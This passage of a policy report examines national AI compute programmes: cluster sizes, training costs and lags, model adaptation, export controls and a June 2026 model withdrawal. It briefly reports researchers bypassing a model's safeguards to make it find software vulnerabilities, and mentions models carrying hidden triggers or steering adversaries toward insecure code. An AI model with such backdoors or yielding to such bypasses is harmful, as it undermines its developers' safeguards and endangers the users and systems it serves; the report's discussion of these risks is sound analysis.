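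UKRI's entry route offers newcomers even less, up to 10,000 chip-hours to use within three months. When there are too many good applications, UKRI chooses among them partly by lottery.

The largest award the university mentions is a million chip-hours for Prima Mente, a company that develops blood tests for dementia. That is about eight days' use of the whole machine, or just over a third of the chip-hours DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. The university describes the resulting model as having 100 billion parameters and trained on 80 trillion tokens. If all the parameters were active and the model read every token once, training would take 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, thirteen times what a million chip-hours can deliver at peak 16-bit speed. Either the model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, or it trained on fewer tokens or for more hours than the university's description implies.

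Gigafactories will be shared too. Public users would have about a third of the capacity if their share of computing time matches the public share of the equipment's cost. At a large site, that would be about 34,000 H100e, enough for 10^26 FLOP in a reference run. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* quotes people in the industry, via another outlet, as saying that the tender also requires operators to divide capacity equally between training and inference. If so, even a full-size site would have only 50,000 H100e for training. However, a bidder with several sites in one country must bring at least one of them to 75,000 H100e, so it cannot reach the minimum by adding up small data centres.

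### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

CNAS defines a sovereign AI project as one that has government backing, is "tied explicitly to national strategic interests", and receives substantial public investment in domestic compute, models or data. By June 2026 it had found 185 such projects. Of these, 59% were for infrastructure, such as data centres and supercomputers, 32% were for models and 9% were for data. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

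The number of projects is a poor guide to capacity, because each project counts once, whatever its size. The Abu Dhabi cloud counts as one entry, as does a partition of a French supercomputer with 112 AMD chips, or a $4.2 million initiative at the University of Cape Town that expects about 100 users in its first year.

Disclosed investment is far more concentrated than the projects are. The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80% of it, and the ten largest spenders for about 90%. The United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two thirds. Among smaller spenders, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, about what the UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer cost.

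As CNAS points out, these sums mix announcements, signed contracts and money already spent, so they exaggerate what exists. They are also a poor guide to how many chips a country has. The $3.54 billion listed for Abu Dhabi's cloud comes to about $885,000 for each of its 4,000 chips. That is many times what the hardware costs, so the budget must cover much more than chips. A country can therefore rank high on investment and still own fewer chips than a poorer country that bought only hardware.

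More than three fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner. Four fifths of those, or about half of all projects, involve an American company. NVIDIA supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share of all projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% in the months after CNAS first published the index in April 2026. That could mean that more countries are working alone, or that newer projects have not yet named their suppliers.

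### Do these programmes have a target?

Leicht argues that most national clusters are too small to train frontier models and that nobody planned them around a known demand for inference. The table of reference runs confirms the claim about size for every machine and site with an official chip count. Only the EU's seven sites together pass 10^27 FLOP, and they will belong to different owners in at least seven countries. If the largest training runs keep tripling every year, they will have grown to nearly 3 × 10^28 FLOP by the time the EU sites reach full size in 2029.

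The record on inference is more mixed. The EU fits his description best. Bidders must show letters of intent from customers, which gives some protection against unused data centres, but the size of the sites is based on a multiple of Europe's largest existing machine rather than a forecast of what Europeans will use. Fakti's sources, anonymous bidders with an interest in easier terms, say few companies want to rent capacity to train their own models. They put current demand at about 30% training and 70% inference, compared with the tender's equal split. The tender itself allows large foreign cloud companies to act as main customers in the early years, which Open Future reads as a sign that European demand may not be enough at first.

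Abu Dhabi's cloud is meant to run AI for the emirate's government and regulated industries without their data leaving the country. Leicht calls this specialised inference, so the criticism doesn't apply here. Four thousand Blackwell chips fill about 56 racks. By the estimates for a civil service of 500,000, that would cover everyone's ordinary requests and let one person in five use agents as heavily as Meta's staff did.

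Britain is harder to place, because none of Leicht's four thresholds is about science. Isambard-AI's users study proteins, air pollution and disease in cows, and some train models on confidential patient records, which is close to what Leicht means by narrow training. A machine for this work can be far smaller than one for training frontier models. The evidence conflicts on whether Isambard-AI is the right size. The university says demand has exceeded capacity in every call for access, while an official evaluation found that capacity was sufficient at first and became tight only more recently (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*).

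The government has at least tried to measure demand since Leicht wrote, though not convincingly. According to Salmon, a study by the consultancy Technopolis estimates that British users need 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year. That would take about 4 million chips running continuously, more than OpenAI and Anthropic had combined at the end of 2025. The study also estimates that national facilities meet 15% of this demand. That is at least 5 billion hours a year, a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply.

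Defenders of these programmes can reply that a government need not choose a target yet. Nobody knows how AI will develop, most chips can do both training and inference, and a country with data centres, power connections and trained staff can change course faster than one without them. DSIT's stated policy is for the AI Research Resource to keep "a flexible mix" of systems for both purposes, with rented cloud capacity for sudden peaks.

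Recent prices support the reply. Leicht warned in 2025 that rents for older chips were low and volatile, so a country without a plan would struggle to earn its money back. By late 2026 Google was paying SpaceX about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that rate, renting Isambard-AI's full capacity for a year would cost about $215 million, most of what the machine cost to build. Older chips probably rent for less than those in Google's contract, but anyone who bought early without a plan has still done better than Leicht expected.

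He gives two answers. The first is that the options come only with scale, and these programmes are too small to matter in the world market. The figures support this. Sales of Blackwell racks suggest that the world had roughly 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, so even 600,000 would have been less than 3% of the total, which has been growing 2.6-fold a year. He compares this with the share of world oil production that makes a country a major oil power, about 5%. His second answer is that if the first clusters find no customers, voters and ministers will not pay for the next ones. Isambard-AI's full order book is evidence against this in Britain, but its users get their time for free, so a government can learn little from it about what they would pay.

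The option also loses value as the chips age. On Epoch AI's index, a GB300 can do the work of about 25 H100s when running agents. If a GH200 scores like an H100, three racks of GB300s could now serve as many agents as all of Isambard-AI, which has fallen from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers within a year. The EU's plan to buy in two phases deals with this better than one large purchase would, because EuroHPC JU will review technology, timing and price before it confirms the second phase. By then, the first customers will have shown whether they want to train models or run them, and nearly two thirds of the chips will still be unbought.

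## Can other countries train at the frontier, and what can they train with less?

A coalition of rich countries could perhaps train a frontier model if it spent about $500 billion over four years and the United States let it buy the chips. A country acting alone would have to accept a model that trails the leaders by a year or more. It could also adapt someone else's model, which takes a few hundred chips and a few weeks.

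### What a serious attempt would cost

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, proposes that the EU, Canada and Australia found a joint company, which Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. He thinks that no single government could pay for the project or withstand American pressure to stop it. His budget has these main items:

| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
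| Payments to limit opposition, such as cheaper electricity and money for host regions | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying about half of the existing AI companies in these countries | 25 |
| Taking over public supercomputers and renting chips until the new sites open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid connections | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht warns that his numbers may be far off, and the power figure looks too low. He expects 3 million Blackwell-class chips to need 5 to 6 gigawatts, including cooling. Based on Epoch AI's figures for the GB200, they would need almost 9 gigawatts, and 6 gigawatts would run only about 2 million chips.

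The number of chips is more convincing. Three million GB200s equal 7.6 million H100e. Leicht thinks the company might release a frontier model within two years. If it had half its chips by then, and divided them between experiments and the final run as MiniMax or OpenAI did, the final run could use between 4 × 10^27 and 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest runs will reach about 9 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2028 if they keep tripling every year. So the plan could just about reach the frontier, but it would fall short if the largest runs went back to growing fivefold a year.

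The company would also have to learn methods that the leading developers keep secret. Leicht proposes hiring about 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year each and some 3,000 other staff, mostly from those developers, because they would bring the methods with them. He expects learning the methods this way to become harder as companies restrict what each employee knows and leave more of the work to AI agents.

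The American government could still refuse to let Nvidia sell the chips. To counter this, Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold things that chipmakers need, above all Europe's machines for printing the most advanced chips. He calls this a highly risky bet. He presents the whole plan as either a blueprint or a proof that the idea is absurd, and he expects no government to attempt it.

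### Pooling what countries already have

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, makes the more modest proposal that countries share the cost of training a model and then each run it on their own chips. The post compares training to writing a book, which costs the same however many people read it, and running the model to printing copies.

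The post relies on supercomputers and data centres that governments are building anyway. Two that are already running, Germany's JUPITER (about 24,000 chips) and Isambard-AI, would together provide 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a reference run, less than a tenth of the compute for a frontier run. The seven planned EU gigafactories would be enough for a frontier run of today's size, but not for one in 2029.

The evidence on talent is also weaker than it looks. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Because that count includes people who left those other countries for American companies, the figure shows whom a project could try to recruit rather than whom it already has.

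The post cites DeepSeek and Mistral as proof that clever design can replace some of the compute. Leicht thinks the low training costs quoted for Chinese models are misleading because they leave out experiments and the coding agents that developers now run for their own research. The record of MiniMax and Z.ai supports his point about experiments.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested a different kind of pooling, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models with private companies. They would begin with a pilot project, gradually invest more and eventually absorb competing projects. This would remove the danger that the United States blocks its allies' access to chips, but it would put the American government in charge, which Leicht's coalition wants to avoid.

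### The case against

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that no state other than the United States and China is on a credible path to training frontier AI independently. Their main reason is that the cost keeps growing. At the current rate of growth, a final training run should cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, so a country that catches up would have to spend far more to stay at the frontier. Leicht's $500 billion would pay for reaching the frontier but not for staying there. He hopes the company would then earn revenue from a protected home market, but admits that it would need subsidies at first.

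Staff and power are the other obstacles. Researchers account for a quarter to a half of development costs. Woodward and Rogoyski think money alone is not enough to acquire the know-how that the best developers have built up. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, and its power supply and cooling take years to arrange. European industry pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry.

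The two sides agree that a single middle-sized country cannot train at the frontier alone, but they differ on how much a rich coalition could speed things up. Leicht believes that high salaries can buy know-how, since researchers already carry methods from one American company to the next. Woodward and Rogoyski, on the other side, cite a figure that supports his case. The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Leicht also points out that Germany built liquefied gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. A terminal is much simpler than a data centre that needs its own power supply, but the example shows that governments can shorten ordinary planning times.

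They also disagree about whether a country benefits from staying slightly behind the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski think it is useful for a state to always be able to build a model as good as the previous year's best. Leicht thinks such a model solves the wrong problem. If the United States withholds its best models, Leicht argues, followers cannot study them and will fall further behind. If it does not, importing them is cheaper than building a domestic one.

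### Can several countries share one training run?

Spreading the chips over several countries would make it easier to find enough electricity and to persuade parliaments to pay. But in ordinary training, all the chips exchange results after every step, and a normal link between cities can't carry that much data.

A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic between sites. Each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data for many steps. The sites then combine their changes into one update, and each continues training from the updated model. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), DiLoCo reaches about the same final performance as ordinary training with far less communication.

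The largest test in recent accounts used a version called Decoupled DiLoCo. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this method trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model was as good as one trained at a single site, and the method needed 236 times less bandwidth than keeping all sites synchronized. Sites could use different generations of chips, and a failure at one did not stop the others.

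Sending 12 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes about 40 seconds at 5 gigabits per second. A frontier model may have several hundred times as many parameters, and sending 10 trillion would take nine hours. Faster links would solve this, and they would cost little compared with sites that cost billions. But each site also has to be large enough to train the whole model by itself, so the method suits seven gigafactories better than dozens of university clusters. Nobody has shown publicly that the method works for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

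France's supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol are working on a related approach, in which national centres train a model together without handing over their data. If it works at scale, the main obstacles to a joint European training run will be finding enough chips and persuading their owners to give them up for months.

### How far behind would a fixed cluster be?

A country that cannot match the largest run can wait until better methods bring the same model within its reach. If they cut the compute needed threefold a year, the delay is:

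lag in years = ln(compute of the frontier run ÷ compute the cluster can supply) ÷ ln(3)

For the frontier run, take the estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos 5. A cluster of 100,000 H100s supplies 3 × 10^26 in a reference run, which is 4.3 times too little. Methods improve by that factor in 1.3 years. Isambard-AI falls short by a factor of 80 and would need four years. The columns cover Epoch AI's range for the rate of improvement:

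| Cluster | H100e | Lag if methods improve twofold a year | Threefold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 6.3 years | 4.0 years | 2.4 years |
| Largest EU AI factory | 25,000 | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |

Woodward and Rogoyski use a similar rate, with the required compute halving every eight months, or falling 2.8-fold a year. Their rate adds one to three months to the lags in the threefold column.

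DeepSeek-V3 is a rough check on the formula. Training it took about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, so the formula predicts a lag of about 20 months. DeepSeek released it 21 months after GPT-4, and it matched or beat GPT-4 on most tests.

The calculation assumes that the follower learns new methods as soon as they exist. DeepSeek came close to doing so because it employed excellent researchers, who invented some of the methods themselves. A national laboratory that waits for publications would learn them later, and some methods are never published.

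It also assumes that the whole machine serves one run for 100 days. If a project got a tenth of Isambard-AI, still far more than any has received, the lag would grow from four years to six. But the figure for Mythos 5 may be too high. If the model took 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the lag would be three months for the 100,000 H100s and just under three years for Isambard-AI.

These lags lengthen as the largest runs grow. If those runs triple annually, a fixed cluster falls another six months behind each year. To stay 1.3 years behind, the country would have to triple its cluster every year too.

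### Brazil and Mexico: is 3 × 10^24 FLOP enough?

In *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) examine what Brazil and Mexico could afford to train if they didn't aim for the frontier. They set a target of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. They call a model trained with this much compute "strategically sufficient", meaning good enough for education, legal reasoning, administrative work and local languages.

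They compare two kinds of chip and two lengths of run. The numbers of chips below follow from their formula, and the costs are theirs:

| Chips and length of run | Number of chips | Total cost, either country |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | 350 | $13.9 million |
| H100, 150 days | 210 | $8.4 million |
| A100, 90 days | 2,240 | about $32.6 million |
| A100, 150 days | 1,340 | about $19.7 million |

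All four scenarios stay below the limits set by Malagon and colleagues of 50,000 chips (from the 2025 American export rules), 10 megawatts of power and $52 million. Nearly all the money goes on hardware, as electricity costs less than $0.4 million in every scenario. The older A100 is cheaper per chip but needs more than twice the total budget. Malagon and colleagues conclude that a country short of chips or money should train for longer.

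The study's cost estimates are too low, mainly because they assume that an H100 achieves 55% of its peak 8-bit speed, while DeepSeek achieved about 17%. The 90-day scenario allows 0.75 million chip-hours for a model that took DeepSeek 2.8 million. With DeepSeek's chip-hours, the 90-day run would need 1,300 H100s and cost about $55 million at the same prices, slightly more than the limit. A 150-day run would still be under the limit, at $33 million. The Brazilian totals also seem to leave out the 16% import duty that the study describes, since they are almost identical to the Mexican ones. No scenario includes the cost of staff, data or experiments.

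The benchmark itself is harder to defend, because Malagon and colleagues took it from one successful model without testing what a school or a court needs. Any fixed amount of compute is also a poor test of whether a country has enough. By late 2026, better methods should allow a good team to match DeepSeek-V3 with about a ninth of the compute, while a less experienced team might use all 3 × 10^24 FLOP and get a worse model. Officials who have used current assistants may also find a 2024-level one inadequate, especially when they can download better ones for free.

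### National models trained from scratch

Switzerland's Apertus shows that compute and quality are only loosely connected. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released it with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, all active, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (2025) puts its training at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million chip-hours, which implies a respectable utilisation of 32%. The training run used twice the compute of DeepSeek-V3, and more than twice what Malagon and colleagues consider sufficient.

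Germany then used much less compute to train Soofi S, which scored higher than Apertus in both English and German. The economy ministry funded the model, which Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. It has about 32 billion parameters but uses only 3.2 billion for each token. The team trained it on nearly 27 trillion tokens between March and May 2026, with at most 512 Nvidia B200 chips in Munich. By the usual formula, that takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a thirteenth of the figure for Apertus.

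The comparison makes Soofi S look slightly better than it should. The Swiss Apertus team wanted to cover more than 1,000 languages, while the German Soofi S team concentrated on two. The Apertus team also removed text whose owners had objected to its use in training, even if they objected after it was collected. The Soofi S team avoided much of the design work by copying the architecture of an open Nvidia model, so part of the gain came from a foreign company's research.

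Both projects publish their data and methods as well as the parameters, so a government can check what went into the models. However, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Apertus 1.5* that fully open models still trail in quality behind those whose developers publish only the parameters. For the new version, they trained the existing 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens, which takes about an eighth of the original compute, and added the ability to understand images and sound.

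### Adapting somebody else's model

The strongest evidence for starting from an existing model comes from Thomson Reuters, a company that sells news and legal information. In August 2026 it presented two Thomson models, developed with Imperial College London. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report in *Thomson* that fewer than 40 engineers and scientists took three months to make the larger one from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using at most 368 B200 chips at once.

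The main difficulty was that a model loses old abilities as it learns new material. The team selected 200 billion tokens from a collection of 19 trillion. About a third came from the company's own documents, a third from rewritten versions of them, and a third from general text to refresh what the model already knew. After training the model on these tokens, the team averaged its new parameters with the old ones, which restored most of the lost abilities. They then trained the model to prefer better answers and used reinforcement learning on research tasks.

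The results, in percent, are from the team's own comparison:

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B, before | Thomson, after | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 | 75.7 |
| Legal work | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 76.1 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 | 33.5 |

Ten of the 24 tests in the average are legal, so the average favours a model trained for lawyers. Without the political neutrality test, Thomson's gain shrinks from 5.5 points to 3.7, and Thomson and Kimi K3 are level. Adaptation clearly worked for the company's own field, but it did not produce a model that matches the best at everything.

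Governments may care more about the change in neutrality than about the legal scores. Most of that change came from an early training stage that corrected the model's answers on contested political questions and took only 210 chip-hours. A government worried about the views built into a Chinese model can apparently change them for about $1,000 of computing. But the same stage lowered the model's robustness score from 66.7 to 42.2, and later training recovered only part of the loss.

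Chen and colleagues put the whole training at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and 88,000 B200-hours. The hours are more reliable than the FLOP total, which depends on utilisation measured on the smaller Thomson model: 85% for the first stage, 66% for preference training, and 35% and 56% for the two stages of reinforcement learning. The 85% cannot be utilisation in the usual sense, because the chips ran at about 7% of their peak in that stage. Qwen3.5-397B has 17 billion active parameters, so training it on the stage's 200 billion tokens takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for a well-tuned run on the similar B300. Correcting the first stage alone halves the total to about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

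An Indian project also continued the training of an existing model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 hours on H200 chips, not counting tests and failed runs. The last column below converts each project's chip-hours into time on the whole of Isambard-AI, counting a B200 as 2.3 H100s:

| Model | Starting point | Chip-hours | Days on Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
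| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | From scratch | 6 million | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | From scratch | 2.8 million | 21 |
| Soofi S | From scratch | 253,000 | 4.4 |
| Thomson, larger model | Qwen3.5-397B | 88,000 | 1.5 |
| Indian reasoning model | Existing model | 53,000 | 0.4 |

Britain could therefore repeat any of these final runs on a machine it already has, but people and experiments cost much more than the final run. Thomson Reuters' final run cost less than $450,000, while the whole project cost about $40 million. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a national model based on open parameters to cost less than $10 million, which seems too low for a first attempt of this quality. A second attempt should be cheaper, because most of Thomson Reuters' money went on research and software it can reuse.

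## Does domestic compute give a country strategic autonomy?

A state has strategic autonomy in AI if it can keep using and directing the technology for its essential purposes when foreign suppliers or governments object. Domestic chips can protect some services, but they would not have prevented the best-known interruption so far, in June 2026, when an American export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. Even countries with large clusters lost access to them.

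### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would take both models offline for every customer, because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

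The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

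| Who | What they lost | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Customers everywhere, including Americans | Fable 5 | About 19 days, longer on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds |
| Selected American organisations | Mythos 5 | At least 14 days |
| Foreign partners in the cybersecurity programme | Mythos 5 | Longer; on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing their return with the government |

All customers kept access to Anthropic's other models. The two new ones had been out for only three days, so a customer who went back to Claude Opus 4.8 had roughly what it had used the week before. But Woodward and Rogoyski stress that some businesses had to stop in the middle of a task and had no contractual remedy. Customers who used the two new models through a cloud platform also lost them, because Anthropic, not the platform, had to comply.

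The political damage was larger. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that French and Dutch politicians from rival parties called for AI sovereignty within days. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 American and allied cyber experts asked Washington to lift the restrictions. The privacy professionals' association IAPP published a calmer analysis, which argued that the order was probably not aimed at Europe, since Americans lost the models too, and that export control may have been the only legal tool available. This is a plausible account of the motive, but American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back, and a European ministry has to plan for export controls whatever the motive behind them.

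The June order may also have been an exception, since American developers earn much of their revenue abroad and don't want to cut off those customers. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that the order overrode that interest, and that governments tend to reuse a measure once they have tried it.

Domestic chips would not have restored access to Fable 5, because running a model requires a copy of its parameters, which Anthropic keeps secret. Even if the company had placed a copy in a foreign government's data centre, the order would still have applied to that government's staff. A ministry could have run an open-weight model on domestic chips, but it could also have used rented chips, which nobody had cut off, or switched to OpenAI. Owning the hardware becomes decisive only if, in a wider conflict, the US government stops American companies from serving a country at all.

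### An interruption takes effect at once

Leicht argues that a country has little time to respond if it loses its foreign supplier, because nobody can stockpile tokens. A domestic cluster, however, can keep answering requests as long as it has electricity and a stored model. This is a strong reason to use domestic compute for services that cannot pause, such as software that helps run a power grid, but a weaker one for a drafting assistant, because officials could write letters themselves during a three-week outage.

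There are cheaper protections. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend having at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, plus an open-weight model at home, and regularly testing switches between them. A second American supplier would have been enough in June, but would not help against an order that covered all American developers. The United States takes similar precautions. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told national-security agencies to use diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

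Leicht doubts that the argument extends to all domestic inference. A country that runs all its inference at home still has to import new chips and models, so he expects only a marginal gain in sovereignty. The gain is mainly time, because a foreign service can disappear within hours, while a halt to chip imports takes years to have its full effect.

### Keeping data at home

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, give the example of a foreign company's cloud that analyses military data. The company could leak the data or interfere with the service, and its government could compel it to cooperate. Civilian customers face a milder version of the problem. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards.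 A ministry that hosts an open-weight model itself sends nothing back to the developer, as Britain's AI Security Institute notes in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

A data centre's location does not determine who controls it. Under a 2024 agreement, the Emirati company G42 owns the physical infrastructure while Microsoft operates it and handles legal compliance. An order to Microsoft could therefore stop a service that runs entirely on Emirati soil. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, warns of "sovereignty as a service", meaning local clouds that look independent but deepen the customer's dependence. This situation is common, since about half of all national AI projects involve an American company.

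Domestic hosting also doesn't make a model trustworthy. Song and colleagues mention models with hidden triggers, and models that are more likely to suggest insecure code to a geopolitical adversary. Such models would do the same harm if a ministry ran them on its own chips. A government therefore needs people who can test models, as well as chips to run them.

The argument about data is sound, but it supports a small, well-guarded site rather than a national building programme. In the earlier example of a civil service of 500,000, one eight-chip server at each site could handle the 5% of requests at the highest security level.

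### Exporting compute

Leicht also considers a much bolder strategy, in which a country with far more chips than it needs exports computing as others export oil. Besides earning rent, the country might gain political power. It could restrict world supply by falsely claiming power shortages or urgent repairs. It could rescue a rich country that had neglected to build its own capacity, much as Germany turned to Qatar for gas after Russia attacked Ukraine. In a serious conflict between the United States and China, it could switch sides and provide its computing to the other side.

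Leicht's rough guide to the share of world compute this would take is 5%, the share that makes a country a major oil power. The right share for compute might be higher, because compute exporters have no cartel like OPEC to coordinate through. It might also be lower, because their customers have no compute reserves.

The United Arab Emirates, which Leicht considers the best candidate, might have 3.5% of the world's compute at the end of 2026 if every planned purchase arrives, less than the 5 to 10% he thought possible. This estimate assumes that the world had 22 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025 and that capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, which would bring the total to about 57 million. The Emirates would have 2 million of these. A 5% share would be 2.9 million H100e, or 2.4 gigawatts of IT power if all the chips are GB200s.

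Such a share is also hard to keep. Leicht mentions up to 20 million H100e for the Emirates in the 2030s, but if world capacity kept growing at the same rate, that would be less than 1% of the total by the end of 2030. He concedes that chips age and sees the lasting advantage in cheap energy and quick construction. A country that can get new chips running when others lack power or public consent will find customers.

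But this kind of exporter depends on imported equipment. The Emirates got access to American chips by accepting export controls and limits on cooperation with China. If they withheld capacity or changed sides, they could expect no more chips, and Leicht himself calls such a move strategic suicide except in a real escalation. Woodward and Rogoyski look for leverage in things that AI producers cannot easily replace, such as Dutch machines for printing chips or Taiwan's factories, and a country can have that kind of leverage without owning a data centre.

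### American law follows the chips

The United States now also claims authority over how foreign data centres use American chips they have already installed. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they are not allowed to import. It requires a licence if a supplier knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s, the figure also given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and about 20 other countries.

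WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the licence requirement applies to anyone who holds the chips, even an operator that had no part in importing them. If a data centre starts serving a Chinese company above the limit, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats this as a new transfer that needs permission. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must ask foreign data centres who their customers are, and if one will not or cannot answer, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.

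Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not ban American chips in allied data centres, because whether a use is allowed depends on the final customer. The rule therefore poses little risk to a ministry that only answers its own staff's requests. A national cluster that rents out spare capacity to cover its costs is more exposed, and a country that hopes to export compute can no longer sell freely to both sides.

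The rules are stricter for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Advanced chips sent there need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud provider can therefore get chips into Brazil more easily than the Brazilian government can. The Bureau may add other countries to the list, and it can impose the licence requirement on individual companies by letter, much as it did with Anthropic in June.

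Courts may strike down parts of the rule. The Bureau previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, and it supported a bill that would let it control this, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale considers the Bureau's authority for parts of the rule unclear. Until a court decides, a foreign owner of American chips has to follow the rule or risk losing future supplies.

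### If chip imports stopped

An embargo on new chips would not stop a country from using the ones it had already installed. The US government has so far been lenient about installed chips. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, US guidance on chips for Chinese-owned companies let genuine data centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they had. The government could be stricter in a conflict, but a ban on using chips inside another country would be much harder to enforce than a ban on shipments.

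To estimate how long the chips would last, the table below uses two annual failure rates, since Leicht notes that chips break and deteriorate over the years but gives no rate. The higher rate, 17.5%, comes from the estimate that something fails every half hour in a training cluster of 100,000 chips, and it assumes that each failure destroys one chip. That is pessimistic, since many failures have other causes and operators can repair them. The lower rate, 5%, is an assumption. The last column uses the lower rate and the 2.6-fold annual growth of world capacity.

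| Years without imports | Chips left, losing 5% a year | Chips left, losing 17.5% a year | Share of world capacity, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 83% | 37% |
| 3 | 86% | 56% | 5% |
| 5 | 77% | 38% | 0.7% |

A service with spare capacity could last for years. The ordinary assistant for 500,000 staff needs 1.7 racks, and a government that wants two independent sites would buy four. Even at the higher failure rate, the government would have enough working chips after four years if technicians could combine the parts that still worked.

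Growing demand is a bigger danger than broken chips. If one in ten of those staff began to use agents heavily, the service would need 30 racks, which a government under embargo could not buy. As long as new open-weight models kept arriving, they would make up some of the difference, because each year's models would do more with the same hardware.

Training would suffer sooner, because at current growth rates a fixed cluster falls about six months further behind the frontier every year, even if none of its chips fail. A bargaining position based on market share would disappear fastest, as the last column shows.

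These estimates assume that the people who run the machines keep working. If an American company operates the data centre, a US government order could stop the service the same day, however new the chips are.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Domestic chips are useful in a cut-off only if there is a good model to run on them. The strongest candidate in the summer of 2026 was Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July and later released for others to run on their own hardware. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested its cyber skills together. Their assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), compares it with GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and with the leading closed models from the United States:

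| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that took full control, out of 41 software flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Whole attack completed, out of 10 attempts | 1 | None reported | 6 or 7 |

The gap is large, but the test conditions exaggerate it for ordinary customers. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, which normally block much of this work. The simulated network had no defenders, so the results don't show what any of the models could do against a well-protected network. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely.

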